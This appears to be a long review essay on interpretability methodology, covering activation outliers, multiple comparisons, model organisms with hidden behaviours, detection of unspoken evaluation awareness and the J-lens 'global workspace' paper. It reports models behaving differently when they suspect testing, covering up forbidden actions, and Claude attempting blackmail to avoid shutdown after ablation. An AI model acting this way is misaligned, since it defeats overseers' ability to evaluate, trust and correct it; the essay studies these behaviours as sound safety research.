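A single large coordinate can determine the cosine similarity between two activations, even when they differ in every other coordinate. The cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) is 100/101, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, it is 0.

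Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five coordinates dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of all four transformers they tested. In XLNet, the worst case, one coordinate of the final layer averaged 180 and the rest averaged about −0.08. After they removed that coordinate, the new similarities between tokens explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones. The coordinates that dominated the similarities did not dominate the models' predictions to the same degree. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation made the similarities agree better with people's judgements of which words are alike.

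Other outliers occur on only a few tokens, often including the first one in the text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that later layers direct most of their attention to these tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the outliers arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add very large values to a few coordinates, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model, and late blocks add matching values of the opposite sign. Between those early and late blocks, the normalised vectors at these tokens are nearly constant. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of the input to an early MLP controls whether the outliers arise.

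One such token can take over a principal component analysis. Suppose the first token's activation has squared length $M$ and the squared lengths of the others add up to $R$. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that a single direction then accounts for at least

$$\frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

of the total, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens align with the first. If the first token has length 100 and 99 others have length 1, that is at least 10,000/10,099, or 99%. Subtracting the average activation, as PCA does, hardly changes this. The first component then separates the first token from all the others and says nothing about the text.

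The first token's large activation affects claims about what different layers do. Earlier work had found that activations seem to collapse onto very few directions in the middle layers, as if the model were compressing the text. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the activations (here, how evenly they spread over different directions) falls to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first layer's MLP from writing to the first token. They still regard the compression as a real stage of processing, partly because the large activation also leads many attention heads to do almost nothing. But a measure that depends so heavily on one token can't show what happens to the others, so anyone who finds stages this way should repeat the analysis without the first token.

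Outliers aren't always so extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average across its models, and never more than about 17%. As a check, it recomputed its results with the five most variable coordinates capped at three standard deviations.

Activations also favour some directions over others, so comparing them with random vectors can exaggerate a result. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) looks for layers that partly cancel what the previous layer added, which it defines as a cosine below −0.1. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. The paper instead compared neighbouring layers on different tokens, where no cancellation should occur, and found a standard deviation of 0.033. The effect survives this comparison, but −0.1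 is now only three standard deviations from zero.

### Choosing the best result

Suppose a researcher tests all 32 layers of a model for a concept that isn't there, each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%.$$

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure is probably lower. But researchers also choose the token position, the prompt and the steering strength. With 32 layers, three positions and five strengths, there are 480 combinations, and an average of 24 will pass by chance, whether or not the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.16% for 32 tests and 0.01% for 480.

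Choosing the best layer also exaggerates the size of an effect. On 625 balanced test examples, a useless probe averages 50% accuracy, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. The best of 32 independent useless probes averages about 54%. Choosing the layer on one set of examples and reporting its accuracy on another removes this bias.

Hand-picked examples are harder to correct for, because the reader doesn't know how many the researcher tried. If a lens gives a striking result on one prompt in ten, someone who tries 40 prompts has a 78% chance of finding at least three, which is enough for an impressive figure in a paper. An automated search can try far more options than a person, which is how Makelov and colleagues found an effective patching direction even in an MLP with random weights.

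Reporting the best setting is fine if the baseline gets the same advantage. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports how many relevant words its method finds at the best of several token positions, and does the same for the baselines.

### Models that are unusually easy to read

Researchers often test interpretability methods on models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour, because they then know the right answer. Minder and colleagues studied 33 such models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had been trained on false facts about a topic such as baking, and others to give dangerous advice, express a love of cats or avoid revealing a word. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences across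 the texts at each of the first five tokens.

These averages revealed the subject of the training. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words that Patchscopes read from them were relevant to that subject, and steering with them produced text that resembled the training data. An AI agent that could see these results and ask five questions identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of the models. An agent that could only talk to the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

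Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by adding the same "baking" vector to every activation, whatever the text. Averaging makes this constant shift easy to see. Over 10,000 texts, it shrinks the random variation between texts by a factor of 100, so a shift one twentieth the size of that variation is five times larger than the remaining noise. By contrast, a behaviour that affects one text in a hundred would contribute only 1% of its strength to the average.

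In a causal test on three models, the researchers measured the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, then replaced the fine-tuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. This made predictions of the training documents worse in all three models and improved predictions of ordinary text in two. The shift therefore helps with the training documents and tends to hurt elsewhere, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing in even one unrelated text for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker, and broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

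Hidden behaviours in real models would probably come from a small part of a varied training set, so success on these test models may not carry over to them. This applies to several results described earlier, such as the model with a trigger for whales that the J++-lens decoded well. Comparisons between methods can also be misleading, because a constant shift favours methods that average over many texts and can hurt others. The shift may also explain the blind spots of activation oracles trained on secret-keeping models.

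Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the behaviour, but this can be difficult. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ten-to-one mixture removed the trace, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. If a method found nothing there, the reason might be that the model had learned less.

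## How can a reader tell a substantive result from an incremental one?

A finding can survive the random controls and corrections described above and still add little to what researchers already knew. How much it adds depends on which of a paper's claims one looks at. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, separates four kinds:

- A scientific claim is about what is in the model, for example that Claude keeps intermediate results in a shared space.
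- A methodological claim is that one tool works better than another, such as the J-lens compared with the logit lens.
- A practical claim is that a tool helps with real work, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.
- An interpretive claim is about what the finding resembles, for example that Claude's shared space is like the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness.

A paper can be new in one of these respects and incremental in the others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found their persona vectors with a standard method, the difference of means, but their discovery that the vectors already work after 0.22% of training was new.

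The claims also need different evidence. A better tool has to beat the existing ones in a fair comparison, but that doesn't show that it will improve anyone's work. An interpretive claim can be wrong even if all the experiments are right.

### Seven questions

These questions are ordered roughly by how much work they take to answer. A reader can often answer the early ones by reading the paper and the work it builds on, while the later ones tend to need experiments by other researchers.

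1. *What was already known?* The fair comparison is with the nearest earlier result. A circle of months in yet another model would add very little, because the statistics of ordinary text predict one. Evidence that a model uses its circle to calculate dates adds more, since GPT-2 has the circle and can't do the arithmetic.

2. *What result would have counted against the claim?* Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. Nanda gives a good example of how to look for a result that would falsify one. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might first work out "France" and then "Paris". Or it might add a general direction for Frenchness to one for capital cities, with no intermediate step. In the second case, swapping "France" for another country inside the model should work about as well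 as swapping "Paris" for another capital. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate step worked significantly better. On Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda's team found that swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy to need an intermediate step. That may be right, but it needs a test on harder questions.

3. *Does it beat the cheapest rival, given equal data and tuning?* For detection, the cheapest rival may be a linear probe or a classifier that counts words. For steering it is a prompt, and for descriptions of activations it is a capable model that reads the text. The rival should also get as much tuning as the new method.

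4. *Does it survive random controls?* Networks with random weights test whether training produced a structure, and random directions test whether the chosen direction is special. Passing one test doesn't make up for skipping the other.

5. *Do interventions agree with readouts?* Nanda's team found that on ambiguous sentences, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" in Qwen. Perhaps the model was working out what kind of text it was reading. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns or continue a rhyme, which supports that reading. However, ablating them had little effect, and so did steering at any single position. The team also chose the test prompts because the tokens were prominent there, and used only two prompts per task. Ablation may have failed because the J-lens estimates directions imperfectly, or steering may have worked because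 it damaged the model. Nanda calls the results preliminary, which seems right.

6. *Does it hold on other models and by other methods?* On Qwen, Nanda's team reproduced the J-lens results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words, got a weak effect when they swapped concepts the model was about to report, and failed to reproduce the results for poetry and arithmetic. A failure like this is hard to interpret if the second model is weaker, so one should first check that it can do the task. Agreement between methods is easier to interpret. In Claude, the intermediate results of a calculation appear in successive bands of layers, and the bands are the same when researchers find the directions by difference of means instead of with the J-lens. An error in the lens is therefore unlikely to explain the bands.

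7. *Does it change what someone can do?* The answer needs to name the task. Natural language autoencoders helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' auditing agents, but did not help a model predict the effects of editing a prompt. Nanda expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses and to produce many false positives, so an auditor would still need another way to confirm them.

### A comparison in detail: does the model know someone is testing it?

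Models can often tell a test from real use, and they may behave better when they think they are being tested. Developers usually measure this awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about tests, but this method is becoming unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

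Activations might reveal this unspoken awareness, but testing a method for detecting it requires knowing when the model really recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to label those cases. They gave Qwen3.5-27B about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training largely stopped Qwen from discussing evaluation in its reasoning, but it still added the § to its answers.

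The § does depend on whether the model treats the conversation as an evaluation. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the § appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset the researchers tried this on. When the prompt stated that it was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5% to 94%.

Without either statement, the § appears mostly on questions that look like exam questions, including 99.7% of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It was slightly less common on prompts where the original Qwen had voiced suspicion that someone wrote a harmful request as a trap (a correlation of −0.09, against 0.42 for remarks about test questions). So the experiment concerns one rather obvious kind of evaluation awareness.

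Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the § with ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the J-lens and an activation oracle. They built them all on the original Qwen, so no method had learned what the § meant. The table shows AUROCs (0.5 is guessing) for the best version of each method and for a second version of the J-lens. All the scores use activations from just before the model starts its reasoning. WildChat contains real conversations with users, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two datasets are for studying evaluation awareness.

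| Prompts | Linear probe | J-lens, Anthropic's readout | J-lens, extended word list | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The J-lens comes last with one word list and first with the other. The researchers score a lens reading by taking the logarithm of the total probability that the lens assigns to words about evaluation. Suppose that the lens assigns 0.1% to "evaluation" and 2% to "quiz" on an exam question, and 0.2% and 0.1% on an ordinary request. A list containing only "evaluation" would rank the ordinary request as more test-like. Adding "quiz" to the list brings the totals to 2.1% and 0.3%, which corrects the ranking without any change to the lens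 or the activations.

The extended version also subtracts the score for words about real-world deployment, so the longer list may not account for the whole rise from 0.531 to 0.717. Either way, how well the J-lens detects something depends partly on the words someone chose. The 0.717 is also the best of 22 scores on these same four datasets, while the probes had ten attempts, so some of the J-lens's 0.056 lead over the probes could come from the extra attempts.

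Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the § with an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any in the table. A method could therefore do well on BBH by picking up the prompt's wording. Leaving BBH out lowers the median to 0.657 for the extended J-lens, 0.562 for the oracle and 0.527 for the probe, which drops from second place to third.

With the oracle's extra training switched off, its median fell from 0.632 to 0.362, so the training looks very valuable. But the researchers had chosen the best of 18 ways of questioning the oracle. When they gave the original Qwen the same choice, its best score was 0.580, and the benefit of training shrank from 0.27 to about 0.05. An AUROC of 0.362 isn't a lack of information either. Reversing the scores would turn it into 0.638, slightly above the trained oracle. (One would need labelled examples to know that the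 scores should be reversed, but the researchers also used labels to choose the oracle's best question.)

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that no method recovers the label reliably. This conclusion is much safer than any ranking of the methods, because choosing the best versions after seeing the scores can only make the methods look better. On Triggers, even the chosen versions were indistinguishable from guessing. Why they failed is less clear, since the activations at that point may not contain the information yet. A probe trained directly on the § would help settle this by showing how much information is there.

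The new labels are probably a more substantial contribution than the scores, because people with a better method can now test it on the same model. They should also want results from a second model.

### Full understanding or present use?

Researchers can agree on how strong a result is and still disagree about whether it counts as progress. For years, several leading groups mainly aimed to explain completely how a model works, in terms of its parts and how they interact. Under that goal, a paper that added a piece to the explanation counted as progress even if nobody could use it yet.

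Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from that goal and towards directly solving problems that matter for advanced AI going well (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team chooses problems where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and judges progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda adds that models are now good enough for researchers to study many of these problems directly. One of his examples is steering a model so that it doesn't think it's being tested, which is useful to an evaluator even if nobody can explain how the model recognises tests.

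Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the newest models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what led to these actions, and they often ask what the model was "thinking" at the time.

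The best argument for this approach is that testing a method on a task can expose mistakes that the field's own measures miss, as comparisons with simple probes did for sparse autoencoders.

But a task on today's models is only a stand-in for the problem people care about, and Barez and colleagues list how faithful such stand-ins are among the field's open problems. For example, a team that judged progress by its score on the BBH prompts might only be getting better at detecting the word "Answer".

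Judging results by performance on tasks also favours methods that already work, while basic science can change which methods are worth building. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence against neurons, many groups have spent years extracting features that they could have studied in the model itself. A monitoring benchmark probably would not have revealed this. Basic research also produces tools that become useful later. The logit lens started as a way to look at GPT-2's predictions, and its descendant, the J-lens, is now a candidate for safety monitoring.

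The disagreement is partly about how soon overseers will need working tools. If they need them within a year or two, a complete account of a model will probably come too late, and partial progress towards one may not help much. But if the most dangerous models are further off, methods tuned to today's models may stop working before they are needed. The two teams' change of direction is some evidence about which problems they find urgent, but weak evidence that full understanding can't be achieved. Anthropic is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise, so a team can do both kinds of work.

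Readers can judge most papers without settling this. Researchers should test a scientific claim with controls and replications, even if nobody has a use for it. A paper that claims to be useful should show that its results help someone do a task better.

### How reliable are these judgements?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well experts agree on a similar question: which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, starting from human ones. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

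Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, but these were only 65 of 353 comparisons, according to Baig and colleagues' full results. For preferences held with weak or medium confidence, agreement was lower after discussion than before.

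To build a benchmark with clearer answers, they kept only preferences stated with strong confidence where the two scores differed by at least two points, and they limited how often each proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

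Agreement isn't accuracy, but a simple model relates them. If each pair has a right answer and two judges each find it with probability $p$, making independent mistakes, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2.$$

Judges who agree 53% of the time are then right about 62% of the time, and judges who agree 77% of the time are right about 87% of the time. If the judges share prejudices, their mistakes aren't independent and their true accuracy could be lower.

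These figures may be too pessimistic for finished papers, which contain results that proposals lack. Still, experts' judgments seem more trustworthy when they see a large difference between two pieces of work than when they rank similar ones. Some disagreements in the study arose only because someone had misread a proposal, so it also helps to go through a paper with another person. Asking a language model is a poor substitute for now. The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and swapping the order of the two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

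### When incremental work is worth more

An incremental result that makes a method cheaper or more reliable can matter more to the people who use it than a new idea. Suppose one tool finds the cause of a problem in 30% of the investigations where it is used, but is so expensive that an auditor can use it in only 10 out of 100. It will solve three cases. A tool that succeeds only 10% of the time but is cheap enough to use in all 100 will solve ten.

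A large part of Nanda's case for the J-lens is that it takes little work and compute. A coding agent given the paper reproduced the lens fairly well, though Nanda advises checking the result. Fitting a lens on four prompts for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs. Sparse autoencoders take more resources to train and involve more choices. Nanda expects them to capture more of the important concepts, but also more unimportant ones.

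The J++-lens is a good example of useful incremental work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, ask readers to treat it like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They noticed that some token positions contribute very noisy slopes to the J-lens's average. The learned weights in their version mostly discard the clusters that give bad readings, and the new lens also filters out spurious words. In their tests, it showed intermediate steps more reliably than both the J-lens and the R-lens. The R-lens already has the modified backward pass, so the clustering and filtering seem to help too. The J++-lens is still a single matrix per layer, so anyone who uses the J-lens can switch to it without changing anything else.

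Reliability matters most when a method runs all the time. Out of a million requests, the monitor in the earlier example caught 95 harmful ones and raised about 10,000 false alarms. Reducing its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to about 1,000, and people might then have time to check them all. However, small improvements are the easiest to produce by accident, so a paper that reports one needs an especially careful comparison.

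## Was the global workspace result of 2026 new?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains all four kinds of claim, and people who disagree about how new it is are often judging different ones. Its scientific claim is that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report when asked, call up on instruction and reason with, while most of its processing does not involve them. Gurnee and colleagues identify this set with the J-space.

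By construction, J-lens vectors make the model more likely to output particular words, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. It is less obvious that the model's reasoning would also depend on them, or that the model could write ordinary text without them.

### Reporting a concept

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports, and then name it. They swapped the J-lens vector of the item Claude had chosen with that of an item outside its ten most likely answers. The new item became one of the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

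To test whether any good direction for "rugby" would have worked equally well, the researchers built concept vectors without the lens. For rugby, they took the activation just before Claude responds to "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part (a combination of 16 J-lens vectors) and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each part scaled to the same size.

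| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item reaches the top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | – | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

When they also held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values, so that later layers couldn't write the new concept back into the J-space, the 5% fell to zero.

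The gap between 59% and 5% is less surprising than it looks. Suppose a concept vector is (1, 4), where the first number makes the model more likely to say "rugby" and the second records facts about rugby without affecting whether the model says the word. The first number accounts for 1/17 of the squared length, or about 6%. Removing it leaves (0, 4), which won't make the model say "rugby" however much we scale it up. The experiment does show that the other 93% contains no second copy of the part that promotes the word. But the table doesn't show that, in general, 6% of the representation is responsible for nearly everything the representation does.

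A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Claude read that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and had to say what it noticed. Injecting the "lightning" vector while Claude read the question made it report lightning at the right point in its answer, and not before. Claude reported most of the injected concepts. Injecting only the remainder of a concept vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

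### Calling up a concept

To test control, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "orange" partway through the copied sentence. When Claude had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". None of these words appeared in the output. A concept appeared in the lens less often when the researchers told Claude to ignore it than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

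The evidence for deliberate control is fairly weak for simple concepts, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling Claude to focus on it. The arithmetic is better evidence because the prompt contains neither "nine" nor "seven", so Claude had to compute them while copying something else.

### Reasoning through an unspoken step

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to 6, although neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement word in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

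Swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer ("8"), so the model seems to use "spider" before it computes "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector works only because it contains a little of the "8" vector.

The researchers then repeated the split on 90 questions, using directions they had found by difference of means. The J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance.

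| What they swapped | Answer changes to match |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

These are the most important numbers in the paper because the model never outputs the intermediate word. Removing the part that makes the model more likely to output "spider" could have left intact what it uses to count legs, but it removed most of the effect.

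The last row is harder to interpret because holding the J-space fixed keeps "spider" there at full strength, where it competes with "ant". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, but the result shows only that the J-space usually has the stronger effect when the two conflict. To test whether the remainder could support the reasoning on its own, one would remove "spider" from the J-space instead of holding it there.

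The paper also tests whether different computations use the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so several computations can use one vector. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times (40%) at normal strength and 101 times (53%) at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst.

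### What Claude can do without it

In the most distinctive experiments, the researchers looked for tasks that don't use the J-space. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Eight passages gave much the same result.

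This doesn't necessarily mean that Claude has separate systems for deliberate and automatic tasks. Every word of the passage is evidence that it is in Spanish, so a model that is only continuing the text may not need a single shared record of the language.

A test with line lengths avoids this problem, because no single word reveals how long a line is. Claude continued passages whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires some record of the character count. It broke its own lines in roughly the right places, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When Claude was asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where Claude broke its lines, but this is weak evidence because there were hardly any readings to swap. The better evidence is that, across 11 passages, the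 count appeared in the J-space only when a question required it.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was already likely to output, so that the test wouldn't just block the answer. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near-perfect to near zero, while most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Claude still did about as well as before at judging sentiment, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice questions. But it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summarising, analogies and sonnets.

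The division between these tasks doesn't match "automatic" and "deliberate" very well. After the ablation, Claude could still answer knowledge questions when it had options to choose from, but not when it had to produce the answer itself, as in TriviaQA. The results for school maths problems count against explaining this as damage mainly to the production of words that aren't in the prompt, because Claude did much better when it wrote out its working, which takes far more words, than when it answered directly. The maths results fit the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results that Claude could otherwise write down.

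### The case that it was incremental

Most elements of the result already existed. Researchers had used the logit lens to read intermediate words since 2020, and according to the global workspace paper, it captures much of the same structure. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues saw "flower" appear in a model's intermediate layers as it translated "fleur" into 花. Researchers had also steered models with concept directions for years. In 2024, Anthropic amplified one such direction in Claude and released the resulting version, which talked constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced two-step recall and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

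Anthropic's blog post about the result doesn't mention the logit lens, so its readers could easily have missed this background. One forum commenter who liked the paper complained that someone who read only the post would think the J-lens was a much bigger advance than it is. That is a fair criticism of the post, but the paper does discuss the logit lens and compares it with the J-lens.

Another objection concerns the word "space". In the middle layers, the J-lens vectors together span most of the residual stream, so the J-space is not a separate subspace reserved for reportable thoughts, though several readers assumed it was. One critic argued that the paper had found a good way to identify meaningful directions but no separate channel for them. On this view, the tasks that survive a swap may simply be those that rely on representations that don't match single tokens, or that have a backup.

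The critic is right about the geometry, but the model could still use the J-space in a special way, just as staff may treat urgent emails differently even though all the company's emails travel through the same network. The evidence for this comes from the interventions, which show only a difference of degree, since the remainder still changed 28% of the answers.

### Nanda's reply and his verdicts

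The same critic asked Nanda why the paper deserved credit for something Nanda already believed. Nanda replied that a detailed study that identifies the directions and shows their causal effects is very different from scattered evidence combined with his own intuitions. He said he could have been wrong, or the structure could have taken a quite different form. For example, a concept might not have had roughly the same direction in different contexts. The critic answered that steering vectors had already shown that it does. Nanda replied that the notable directions here represent steps in a computation, which needn't appear in the input or the output.

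Nanda has the better of this exchange, though only for part of the paper.

Steering vectors show that a direction can change a model's output. The two-step experiments test whether the model itself stores an intermediate result along that direction and later uses it, which steering vectors don't show. The rhyme and two-step recall results, though, mostly confirmed on a larger scale what earlier work had found.

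Anthropic invited Nanda to review the paper, but he works for a competitor and had no part in the research. The verdicts in Nanda's own commentary differ a lot from claim to claim:

- **Scientific.** He is persuaded that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate variables, and calls the evidence overwhelming. He had already suspected this, so he didn't need much convincing. He is less sure of the finer details, such as the structure of the space, some of which may have other explanations or fail to carry over to other models.
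- **Methodological.** He accepts that the J-lens beats the logit lens, but finds this much less interesting.
- **Practical.** He is somewhat persuaded, and wants to use the J-lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. He expects it to be moderately useful.
- **Interpretive.** He gives no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace, and the paper didn't move him much on whether models are conscious.

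Nanda found one small experiment especially hard to explain away. Claude saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and read that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat the choice or switch. At the prompt's final full stop, the J-lens showed words that suited the outcome, such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one for the other reversed Claude's choice, in both directions. Nanda sees no good reason for the model to represent a strategy at a full stop unless it later uses that strategy.

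### Replications on open models

Nanda also reports that he and two junior researchers replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, which is a somewhat generous summary. The tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, and telling the model what to think about worked moderately well. Scores looked poor on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, but the team counted this as a success because their data allowed only one right answer and related words ranked much higher.

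The replication was weakest on the tests closest to the claim about reasoning. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and in multi-step recall, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. A weaker model, easy questions or mistakes by the researchers could explain these results. Still, the replication is stronger evidence that the J-lens can read concepts than that models reason with them.

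A forum commenter outside Anthropic repeated the split between the J-space part and the remainder on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. When the commenter injected the J-space part of one concept together with the remainder of another, the model named only the first concept, while a natural language autoencoder described both. This agrees with the results for Claude. The commenter also found that the model got smoothly better at reporting a concept as the J-space part included more J-lens vectors. If this is right, the boundary of the J-space depends partly on how many vectors the researcher allows.

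Other people have rebuilt the lens. *JLence* is a from-scratch version for Qwen and Gemma models that runs on a Mac. It includes a check that compares its slopes with direct measurements, and the two agree to within about 2%. This confirms that the calculation is right, but not that the model uses what the lens finds.

### GPT-2 and the pull of common words

A self-described beginner, who used AI to write the code, compared the two lenses on GPT-2 by applying both to 60 prompts and recording how highly each ranked the token that the model would go on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium version (355 million). The remaining layer was practically a tie.

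The author's inexperience isn't a good reason to dismiss this result. The code passed sensible checks, including that the J-lens gives exactly the logit lens's readings when $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. A better reason for caution is that the test measures how well a lens predicts the next token, and the J-lens was also the worst lens at that on Claude. A second test, on tokens up to five places ahead, should have suited the J-lens better, but on the small model the J-lens gave those tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. That is a failure for the J-lens, although neither test measures whether a lens finds intermediate concepts. Models this small may have few such concepts, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

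The first few tokens of each text, which often have very large activations, probably caused part of the problem. Leaving out the first 32 positions when fitting the lens improved its typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but it still did worse at every layer.

The more useful lesson is that common words made both lenses look better than they were. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a constant vector to every activation, which raises the scores of some tokens regardless of the text. These increases had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of each token's frequency. Without them, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer, out of about 50,000 tokens, worsened from 43 to 910, but it still did better than the J-lens, whose median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992.

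A lens can even score better than another lens this way. When the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each $J_\ell$, the J-lens seemed to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it gave only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The hundred most common words make up roughly half of ordinary English text, so a lens that always listed them, whatever the activation, would have the right word in its top hundred about half the time. Anyone comparing lenses should include this fixed list as a baseline and read the words each lens gives.

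One commenter suggested that the same constant inflates the paper's estimate that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts. That seems unlikely, because the estimate comes from rebuilding activations out of J-lens vectors, which doesn't involve the constant. Qwen and Llama models don't have such a constant.

### Can it detect anything?

In one of the paper's examples of practical use, an auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic, and Claude ignored them without saying why. The J-lens showed "fake" and "injection", which suggests Claude took the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda writes that this explanation wouldn't have occurred to him on a first reading.

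In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "scenario", it wrote this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail 13 times. Nanda is more cautious about this result. Removing those directions also makes Claude less likely to write the words, and what it has written affects what it does next.

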